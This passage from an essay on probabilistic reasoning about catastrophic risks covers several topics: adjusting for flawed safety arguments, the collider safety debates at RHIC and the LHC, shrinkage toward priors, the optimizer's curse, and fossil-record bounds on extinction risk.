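The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. The total would be almost the same if the report had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, because that would only reduce P(X | A) to zero.

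The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument for danger gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the reader thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of being sound and that the risk is 1 per cent if it isn't. Then:

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.277

The reader should therefore put the risk at about 28 per cent.

### The number that no argument provides

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong moves an estimate from P(X | A) towards P(X | not-A), so it raises the estimate only if P(X | not-A) is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that such doubt could also lower an ordinary estimate, but argue that when an argument gives one in a billion, almost any other number is higher. They are right, but the size of the increase still depends on the value the reader picks for P(X | not-A). The table varies only that value in the two examples.

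| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total for the safety argument | Total for the danger argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 in a billion | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 27.1% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 | 27.7% |
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 | 62% |

The total for the safety argument depends almost entirely on the risk if the argument is wrong, which the argument can't provide. The total for the danger argument depends much less on that risk, unless it is high, and more on how likely the argument is to be sound. If that chance were 3 per cent instead of 30, the total would be about 3.7 per cent.

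P(X | not-A) is close to a prior, since it is roughly the probability a reader would give X without the argument, and people choose priors in different ways. Good records can help with some events. Even if a calculation of lottery odds is wrong, anyone can tell from how many tickets are sold and how few people win that a ticket doesn't have a 1 in 1,000 chance of the jackpot. There are no such records for a physics experiment that nobody has tried, and Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to know the probability.

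The number also depends on what counts as a flaw. If every small slip counts, P(not-A) will be high, but P(X | not-A) should be low, because most arguments with small slips still reach roughly the right answer. If only mistakes that overturn the conclusion count, P(not-A) will be lower and P(X | not-A) higher. Either definition works if it is used for both terms, but combining the frequency of small slips with the danger of a fatal mistake gives a total that is too high.

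Applying the formula to a figure that already allows for argument failure would also be a mistake, because it would count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's credences in his six premises, for example, may already reflect some doubt about his reasoning. For an estimate as moderate as his 5 per cent, the correction could also raise or lower the figure, depending on whether the reader would put the risk above or below 5 per cent without his argument.

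### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about models. An astronomer who doesn't know an asteroid's exact speed is uncertain about a parameter, and can repeat the calculation with a range of speeds. If the astronomer also doesn't know whether the pull of other planets matters, that is uncertainty about the model, and the astronomer can compare models with and without that pull. In both cases the astronomer knows what is in doubt and can include it in the estimate.

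An argument can also fail because of mistakes that nobody has noticed. Trying more input values won't reveal a wrong sign in an equation or a force that physicists haven't discovered. A careful argument can include the chance that one of its parts is wrong, but accounting for the chance that the whole argument is wrong takes a further argument, which might also be flawed.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory (T), the model that applies the theory to the case (M) and the calculations (C). They assume that the chance of a slip in the calculations doesn't depend on the other two, so the probability that the whole argument is sound is:

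P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

They require the theory and model to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in atoms.

The paper gives historical examples of all three kinds of failure. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the reactions of one kind of lithium in the fuel, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's failure was one of theory. In the 19th century he calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, so he could not have found the mistake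 by varying the numbers in his model.

### Bounds and estimates at Brookhaven

Physicists had to assess a risk of this kind before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions between gold nuclei might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

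Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to doubt that such strangelets could exist or that RHIC could make them. They also had evidence from nature, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. Wit Busza and three colleagues based their argument on the Moon, which has survived such collisions for 4.5 billion years. Arnon Dar and two colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, based theirs on how often astronomers see stars explode. Each group calculated an upper bound on the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth during its planned ten years. Dar's group gave 1 in 50 million as its main bound. Busza's group gave three bounds, based on assumptions that varied in caution, and the highest was about 1 in 10,000. They wrote that even this left "a comfortable margin of error".

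In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) objected to treating these bounds as sufficient reassurance. An estimate is a best guess at the size of a risk, whereas a bound is a level that the risk is unlikely to exceed. Someone who has eaten at a restaurant ten times without falling ill can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of illness per meal is below about 26 per cent. The food may be perfectly safe, but ten meals are too few to justify a tighter bound.

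Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the risk from RHIC would be exactly zero if current theory was right. But he argued that people who rely on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows. A 1 in 50 million chance of killing 6 billion people amounts to 120 deaths on average. Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The weakest bound from Busza's group allowed 600,000 deaths on average.

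Dar's group also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound works out at 1 in 500 million per year, and a yearly risk that high would give the Earth about a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed over that period. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) points out that there is no guarantee RHIC would ever destroy the Earth, however long it ran. That is correct, since the true risk may be zero, but the bound still doesn't show that such a long run would be safe.

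After Kent's criticism, Busza's group removed the reassuring remarks, refined the calculation to get bounds ten times lower, and wrote that they weren't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also stressed that they found the theoretical arguments convincing without the bounds. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he was troubled that, as he understood it, the American government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version.

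Kent objects that a bound of 1 in 10,000 is too weak when the whole world is at stake, even if every step in the safety argument were sound. Ord and colleagues add that even a much lower bound isn't enough unless the argument for it is very reliable. They count about 30 steps in the argument from Dar's group. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the bound.

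The reasoning from survival turned out to have a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that even if such collisions often destroyed planets, all observers would be living on planets that had survived so far. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form and concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years. The case shows that experts can overlook a serious flaw in an argument about the end of the world. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, since the corrected bound was lower than the one from Dar's group.

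### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up near Geneva in 2008, raised a different fear, that it could make microscopic black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space imply that this is possible. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) assessed the danger for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Four of the five worked in CERN's own Theory Division.

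Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth, equivalent to running the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) gives 6 × 10²² from a separate calculation, so a large arithmetical error is unlikely. But both calculations depend on the natural collisions being a fair comparison, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge one respect in which they aren't. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC could be slow enough to stay.

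They therefore relied on several arguments, drawing on a long paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano:

- Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but nobody has directly observed.
- If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays, and both are still here.
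- If they were stable and neutral, very dense stars such as white dwarfs would still have trapped them. Any that could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago.

Ellis and colleagues concluded that the black holes presented no conceivable danger.

Ord and colleagues praised this use of several arguments but didn't think it settled the matter. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no argument that it was that low, but they had no argument that it was higher either. Their calculation shows that the safety report left a question open, not that the LHC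 was dangerous. The collider has since run for years without harm, which we would expect whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

### How often are scientists wrong?

To estimate how often scientific arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked first at retractions. In MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws should be higher still. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

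In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the American legal scholar Eric Johnson applies this reasoning to the courts. Opponents of the LHC sued in Hawaii to stop it, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. When the physics in such a case is too hard for any outsider to follow, Johnson suggests that the judge assess how likely the safety argument is to be wrong by looking at how new its theories are, how many assumptions it rests on, who wrote it and how earlier assurances turned out.

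The earlier assurances about black holes had not lasted long. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 theorists showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report relied on Hawking radiation to argue that any black holes would be harmless, but the next year William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation, questioned it. CERN then commissioned the work that led to the 2008 arguments. Johnson doesn't say whether a court should stop the LHC, but he thinks this history justifies a hearing.

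Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, uses error rates collected by Ord and colleagues to suggest something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the LHC assessment is flawed. He says that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the total risk. That limit is far too high to be much use, because the total risk would reach it only if a flaw in the assessment made disaster certain, and Johnson himself says that a flaw wouldn't show the LHC to be dangerous. The 1 in 10 figure also comes from the sample in which most errors were minor, so using it as a limit combines the frequency of minor mistakes with the consequences of the worst one.

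His criticism of the way CERN talked about the risk is stronger. CERN's chief science officer told a journalist that officials were instructed to say the probability of disaster was zero. Zero may be a fair value for P(X | A), the probability if the physics is right. It is the right value for P(X) only if the argument is certain to be sound, or if disaster would be impossible even if the argument were wrong.

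A defender of the LHC can object that general error rates are weak evidence about this particular argument. Most medical papers get a few reviewers and then very little attention, whereas physicists around the world had reason to check the LHC report. Ord and colleagues concede that errors may be rarer in the hard sciences. Johnson says the objection might be quite valid, but replies that few people had both the training and the incentive to test such a complicated paper, and that most of those who did were close to CERN. Castle Bravo also shows that physicists can make large mistakes when the stakes are high.

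Earlier safety arguments about colliders are a closer comparison than medical papers. Several needed correcting within a few years, so flaws seem fairly common. None of the corrections revealed a real danger, which suggests that P(X | not-A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is low. But there are too few cases to estimate either rate reliably.

We don't need precise rates to show that a reported risk of one in a billion shouldn't be taken at face value. Ord and colleagues apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should simply believe the report, and a 10 per cent chance that their revised figure of one in a million is right. The average is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. But this calculation assumes their value of 1 in 1,000 for P(X | not-A), and someone who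 thinks disaster would be nearly impossible even if the report's argument were wrong would get a much smaller increase.

### When several arguments fail together

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that the conclusion has no sound support. The chance that both arguments are flawed is:

P(not-A₁ and not-A₂) = P(not-A₁) × P(not-A₂ | not-A₁)

Three arguments that each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed have a one in a million chance of all being flawed, if their flaws are independent. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three rely on the same false assumption, the chance that they are all flawed is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding more arguments that rely on that assumption can't bring the chance below that.

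Kent warned that the arguments for RHIC's safety might fail together. Physicists had to use theory to work out what the Moon's survival implied about RHIC, so a mistake in the theory might undermine both the theoretical arguments and the evidence from the Moon. That would weaken any claim that the two were reassuring together even if neither was enough alone. Evidence can also share a source. The argument from white dwarfs depends on eight stars, and Johnson found that the observations of five of them came from a single paper, so an error in that paper could remove most of the evidence.

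Two arguments for safety are more reliable together when one is more likely to hold if the other fails. A black hole would lose its electric charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation, which would make it evaporate. Ellis and colleagues therefore reason that if black holes didn't evaporate, they probably wouldn't lose their charge either, and the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays. If black holes could lose their charge without evaporating, both the evaporation argument and the cosmic-ray argument would fail, and safety would depend on the argument from dense stars. Ellis and colleagues know of no consistent theory in which black holes do this, but theorists also once thought that the LHC couldn't make black holes at all.

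Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat important calculations, and that one team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while another tries to assess it neutrally. This should catch many slips and biases, but it is less likely to catch a mistake in a theory that both teams learned as students. Kelvin's contemporaries, for example, could have repeated his calculation perfectly and still been wrong about the age of the Earth.

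## Should confidence in a risk fall as the evidence gets thinner?

Readers need a prior to decide how far a weak argument should move them, just as they need one to correct for an argument that may be flawed. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a credence of about 1 in 28 to 1 in 10, but it raises a credence of 1 in 100,000 to only about 3 in 100,000. A high estimate based on thin evidence therefore requires a high prior. People with a low prior should lower their estimate towards it as the evidence gets thinner.

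### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, applied it to claims about how much good a donation does. He argued against donors who multiplied several rough guesses together and treated the product as the answer. Some of them thought charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, because saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

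Karnofsky's simplest example compares two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more, but a ranking by average puts the new one first. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, avoids this problem with a formula:

adjusted rating = (v × R + 10 × 3.66) / (v + 10)

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average, and 3.66 is the average for all beers on the site. In effect, every beer starts with ten reviews of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant a score of 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

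An argument about extinction has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky's general version uses bell curves. The prior has a centre and a standard deviation, which measures how far the truth typically lies from that centre. The new estimate's standard deviation measures its typical error. The adjusted figure is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. An estimate with twice the error therefore gets a quarter of the weight.

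Karnofsky used this model to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a little money and threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. Even if the victim thinks the threat has only a 0.01 per cent chance of being real, paying seems justified if the number of people is large enough. Karnofsky assumed that the prior for the value of any action is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a claim of value X has an error as large as X. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so more extravagant threats count for less. This happens only because the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at 1, a claim of 100 would shrink only to 50.

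Toby Ord replied in the comments that he accepted the principle. For example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next, because the population average is 100. But he disagreed about the shape of the prior. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations above the centre has a probability of less than 1 in 10²³, so ordinary evidence could never make it believable. Ord thought a bell curve was wrong for Pascal's mugging and for the one-in-a-billion safety reports he had written about with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, but he didn't explain why in his comment.

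### The largest of many rough estimates

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave another reason to distrust high estimates. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimated value will usually find that it turns out worse than expected, even if their estimates have no general tendency to be too high or too low. This is because an option is more likely to be picked if the analyst happened to overestimate it.

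*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post about the same problem, quotes a textbook example. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average. With 30 options it will be about 2. The problem is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the three true values are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three units apart, the average disappointment is 0.07. These figures come from a correction to their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

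The same thing can happen with a list of risks. Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of 1 in 100,000, and someone's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 1.2 per cent. Anyone who looked at the top of the list would think that risk was a serious danger, although it is no more likely than the other nine.

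Options whose estimates have larger errors are more likely to rank first. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. Half were well tested, with errors of about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of about 200. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative programme in 93 per cent of the simulations, and this was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate. Shrinkage, which multiplied the well-tested estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2, worked better still, and it made the top estimate as likely to be too low as too high.

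The curse might help explain why hard-to-study risks top lists like Ord's. But it applies to raw estimates, and Ord's figures are overall credences, so he may already have allowed for the weakness of the evidence. titotal warns against correcting twice for GiveWell, which already multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment.

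The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how much the true values vary. If the speculative programmes' true effects had a standard deviation of 400 lives instead of 100, their estimates should get the same weight as the well-tested ones, 0.8. New technologies may well vary more in how dangerous they are than natural hazards do. A critic who wants to shrink the estimate for AI more than the estimate for volcanoes therefore has to show that errors are larger relative to real differences for new technologies than for natural hazards, and there is no data from extinctions on the errors or the differences.

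### An illustration in powers of ten

Estimates of existential risk differ by factors of thousands or millions, so they are easier to compare in powers of ten. In a made-up example, a reader's prior is a bell curve centred on 1 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The reader therefore thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that much better research would support a figure between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The reader then hears an argument that points to a risk of 1 in 10.

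If the argument's typical error is also one power of ten, the argument and the prior get equal weight. The two figures are −5 and −1 as powers of ten, so the combined estimate is halfway between them at −3, or 1 in 1,000. If the argument's typical error is half a power of ten, it gets four times the prior's weight, and if the error is three powers, it gets one-ninth of the prior's weight.

| Argument's typical error | Middle estimate | Average |
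|---|---|---|
| Half a power of ten | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| One power of ten | 0.1% | 0.38% |
| Three powers of ten | about 1 in 40,000 | about 1 in 3,700 |

The argument gives an estimate of 1 in 10 in all three rows, and only its reliability changes. If its error is half a power of ten, a reader who began as a sceptic ends up quite worried, but if the error is three powers of ten, the reader's middle estimate barely changes.

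Disagreement among experts gives some idea of how large these errors are in practice. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so at least one of them was wrong by five powers of ten or more. The most extreme answers exaggerate the typical error, but for such a question it would be hard to defend assuming that the typical error is only half a power of ten.

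### The middle estimate and the average

The right figure is equally likely to be above or below the middle estimate. The average is higher because, when the possibilities are spread evenly across powers of ten, the high ones raise it much more than the low ones lower it. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, the midpoint in powers of ten is 1 in 100, but the average is about 1 in 20.

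The average is the right number to use for a bet. Suppose there were 10,000 separate risks like the one in the table's second row. From the middle estimate of 0.1 per cent, you would expect 10 disasters, but about 38 would happen, because a minority of the risks would be far more dangerous than 1 in 1,000. An insurer that sold a £1 million policy on each risk would lose money if it charged £1,000 per policy, the price based on the middle estimate. It would need to charge about £3,800 to break even.

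As the evidence gets thinner from the first row to the last, the middle estimate falls by a factor of about 630, but the average falls by a factor of only about 100. In the last row, there is slightly less than a 5 per cent chance that the right figure is above 1 in 1,000, but this possibility contributes about 70 per cent of the average. A reader who ignored the argument completely would still have an average of about 1 in 7,000, although their prior is centred on 1 in 100,000. Someone who reports only a middle estimate may therefore make a risk seem much less important for decisions than their own beliefs imply. But the average depends heavily on the upper end of the prior, which is especially hard to check.

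A different prior also changes the result. The next table gives the middle estimates for priors with three different centres, each with a standard deviation of one power of ten.

| Centre of the prior | Error of half a power | Error of one power | Error of three powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1% | 1 in 630 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.6% | 0.01% | 1 in 2.5 million |

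A fairly reliable argument brings people whose priors differ by a factor of 10,000 to within a factor of about 6 of each other, while a very unreliable one leaves them differing by a factor of about 4,000. When the evidence is thin, people who want to settle a disagreement about a risk therefore have to argue mostly about their priors.

### What the fossil record can settle

Humanity's long survival, which Ord cited when he rated natural hazards low, is the best-documented basis for a prior. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that natural hazards have always had the same chance μ of causing human extinction in any given year. The chance of surviving t years is then:

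P(survive t years) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the start of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, these three limits are about 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700.

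This reasoning may have the same gap as the argument from the Earth's survival at Brookhaven, because only a species that survived could study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest model, correcting for this gap changes the limits by less than a factor of two. If the yearly risk were very high, the few species that survived to develop science would have done so quickly, and their records would be short. The argument fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, which they consider implausible.

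Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on human survival. Fossil studies put the extinction rate for mammals as high as 1.8 per million species-years, or about a 1 in 5,600 chance per century for a given species. Hominin species, which include humans and their extinct relatives, typically lasted about 970,000 years after correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are consistent with the limits, and humans may be safer than a typical mammal because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat many foods.

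Together they support a low prior for natural hazards, but not for new technologies. Applying the same method to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons gives a limit of about 2.8 per cent a year, which even most pessimists would accept. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They calculate that if 0.1 per cent of nuclear wars caused extinction, President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis would imply an extinction risk for 1962 more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. That calculation depends on the assumed 0.1 per cent and on Kennedy's estimate, which was a guess.

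A more general reason for a low prior is that extinction is hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to respond in time. This applies to pandemics, weapons and volcanoes. But the paper adds that new technology may make weapons more devastating. The argument is also weaker for other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship.

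### Priors for new technologies

People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. How much this counts against the next prediction depends on the probability assigned to it. Suppose there have been 100 independent predictions. If each had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all would fail is about 1 in 38,000. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it is about 37 per cent. Such a record would be strong evidence against a 10 per cent chance but little evidence against a 1 per cent chance.

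Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so predictions of smaller disasters make a fairer test. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and they did not. But virologists warned for years that another coronavirus might cause a pandemic, and in 2020 one did. The success rate depends on which predictions one counts. Counting religious prophecies would lower it, but they resemble a technical argument about mirror bacteria only in their conclusion.

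The prior we get from past technologies also depends on which ones we count. People have invented many thousands of things, and none has ended humanity, which suggests a tiny prior probability that the next invention will. But most of those inventions, such as the zip and the bicycle, had no conceivable way of killing everyone. If we count only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, none of the three has ended humanity, which is compatible with almost any rate below a half. Statisticians call the group of cases used for comparison a reference class. Karnofsky had the same problem with charities, because he couldn't say whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities.

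He relied on intuition instead, because he thought his brain drew on more information than he could put into a formula. He admitted that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants to. One piece of evidence for his scepticism was that the more GiveWell investigated an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness, the more unjustified optimism it tended to find. Thorstad's posts about climate change support his argument in a similar way, by describing high estimates that did not survive close examination. But both records come from subjects that people could investigate, so applying them to subjects that people can't investigate requires a further argument.

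Some people base their prior for AI risk on what has happened to species that met a more capable one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other hominins to extinction. This comparison suggests a much higher prior than comparisons with the zip and the bicycle do. But people design AI systems, choose which ones to keep and can test them before release, and Neanderthals had no such control over modern humans. Neanderthals and modern humans also needed much the same food and territory, while AI systems and people may not. Some less capable species, such as rats and pigeons, have flourished alongside humans. The comparison makes it harder to dismiss the danger as unprecedented, but it isn't enough to estimate a probability, and it doesn't apply to mirror bacteria.

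Someone who finds no reference class convincing might give every possible outcome the same probability, a rule called the principle of indifference. The answer then depends on how they divide up the outcomes. If the possibilities for this century are extinction and survival, extinction gets 50 per cent. If they are extinction, permanent dictatorship and neither, extinction gets 33 per cent, and existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and permanent dictatorship, gets 67 per cent. If humanity is equally likely to end in any of the next 1,000 centuries, extinction this century gets 0.1 per cent.

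Spreading credence evenly over possible levels of risk has the same problem. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 50 per cent. If credence is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a billion to 1, the average is about 4.8 per cent and the median is about 1 in 32,000. Someone who knows nothing about the risk has no reason to prefer one scale to the other, so they can't use this method to settle on an estimate.

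### Thorstad on "nontrivial" probabilities

Thorstad thinks people should start by assigning very low probabilities to surprising claims about the future. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), he complains that defenders of such claims often assert that the probability isn't trivial without showing that the claim was plausible to begin with or that there is good evidence for it. They say that the claim must have at least a 1 per cent chance of being true, and that 1 per cent is enough when so much is at stake.

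His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Whether this is true affects how much good preventing a catastrophe today would do. If the risk stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, humanity would last only about six centuries on average, so surviving this one would gain it little time. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk therefore tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

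The strong versions of the hypothesis claim that existential risk is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it's obvious that the probability that all three claims are true is near 1 per cent, or even near 1 in 100,000.

He compares it with a "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would readily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can invent endless such stories, and most must be very improbable, because incompatible stories can't all be true. If each got 1 per cent just for being named, 101 incompatible stories would add up to more than 100 per cent.

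The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1 per cent only as an example to explain how expected value works, for readers who already found such a figure reasonable. He thought the time of carols was far less credible than the time of perils. He also objected that Thorstad's earlier work had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" and the hypothesis "probably false", since a claim that is probably false can still have a 1 per cent, or even a 30 per cent, chance of being true.

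Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" is too weak for Thorstad's purpose. But his reply doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint against anyone who offers the 1 per cent as a reason to accept the conclusion. A reader who doesn't already share that estimate needs evidence or a reference class, and an example provides neither.

### Tiny probabilities need support too

Thorstad's point about incompatible stories applies best when the stories are detailed. A broad claim covers many stories, and their probabilities add up. Suppose there are 1,000 incompatible ways the century could go, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If humanity dies out in 100 of them, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, even though each story is improbable. Strong versions of the time of perils hypothesis fall between broad and detailed, because they allow many routes to safety but require the risk to stay low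 for an extremely long time.

Giving a risk an extremely low probability is a very confident claim. Someone who made one judgement every second and was wrong only once in 10¹⁵ times would make a mistake about once every 30 million years. We can be this confident that a story about endless carols is false because it has so many equally silly rivals. Nobody has a list of rivals that long for a question such as whether people can control very capable AI systems. A very low estimate of that risk would need a strong argument for safety, and that argument might also be wrong.

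Shrinkage also raises estimates that are far below the prior. If the reader with a prior centred on 1 in 100,000 hears an argument, with an error of one power of ten, that the risk is only 1 in 1 billion, their middle estimate should be 1 in 10 million. The sceptic's argument lowers the reader's estimate, but it gets no more weight than an equally unreliable argument for danger.

Ordinary evidence can sometimes overcome a low prior. In a lottery that draws 6 numbers from 59, any particular result has a probability of about 1 in 45 million, yet people reasonably believe the result they read in a newspaper. If the newspaper misprints one result in 100, and the misprints are spread evenly over all the other combinations, readers should be 99 per cent confident in the one it prints. The likelihood ratio is enormous because a misprint would almost never produce that exact combination. Ordinary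 evidence can support an extraordinary claim if it would rarely appear when the claim was false, but clever arguments for a catastrophe seldom meet this condition.

Ord's objection to the bell curve also affects how far evidence should move someone. Suppose the reader in the illustration gives a 1 per cent chance to the risk really being 1 in 10, and leaves the other 99 per cent in the original bell curve. The reader then hears the argument that points to 1 in 10, with an error of one power of ten. Such an argument is about 77 times as likely to point to 1 in 10 if that is the true risk as it is under the bell curve. The reader's credence that the risk is 1 in 10 should rise from 1 per cent to about 44 per cent. The average risk would then be about 4.6 per cent, twelve times the 0.38 per cent from the bell curve alone. If the reader had set aside only 0.01 per cent, the average would be about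 0.45 per cent.

Much of the disagreement could therefore be about whether the initial probability that a risk is truly high should be 1 per cent or something closer to 1 in 10,000. To choose between those figures on evidence, people would need to know how often dangers that looked this serious at first still did after researchers had studied them properly.

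## Can it be reasonable to worry more about a risk that cannot be examined?

Suppose most dangers that look serious at first turn out to be minor once researchers study them. The risk estimates for those dangers will fall, but the estimate for a danger nobody can study will stay the same and may end up the highest. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Ben Garfinkel argues that this can happen even when everyone reasons well.

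Garfinkel thinks that, for a small number of proposed risks, someone who has just heard a plausible case for catastrophe can reasonably think there is about a 10 per cent chance that the risk is major. A major risk is one with a high chance of ending in existential catastrophe by default. That person should also think there is about a 90 per cent chance that a much clearer understanding would leave them less worried. Researchers can get much of that understanding for climate change but not yet for misaligned AI, and Garfinkel finds it hard to see how anyone could become really confident that AI posed little risk, even if that were true.

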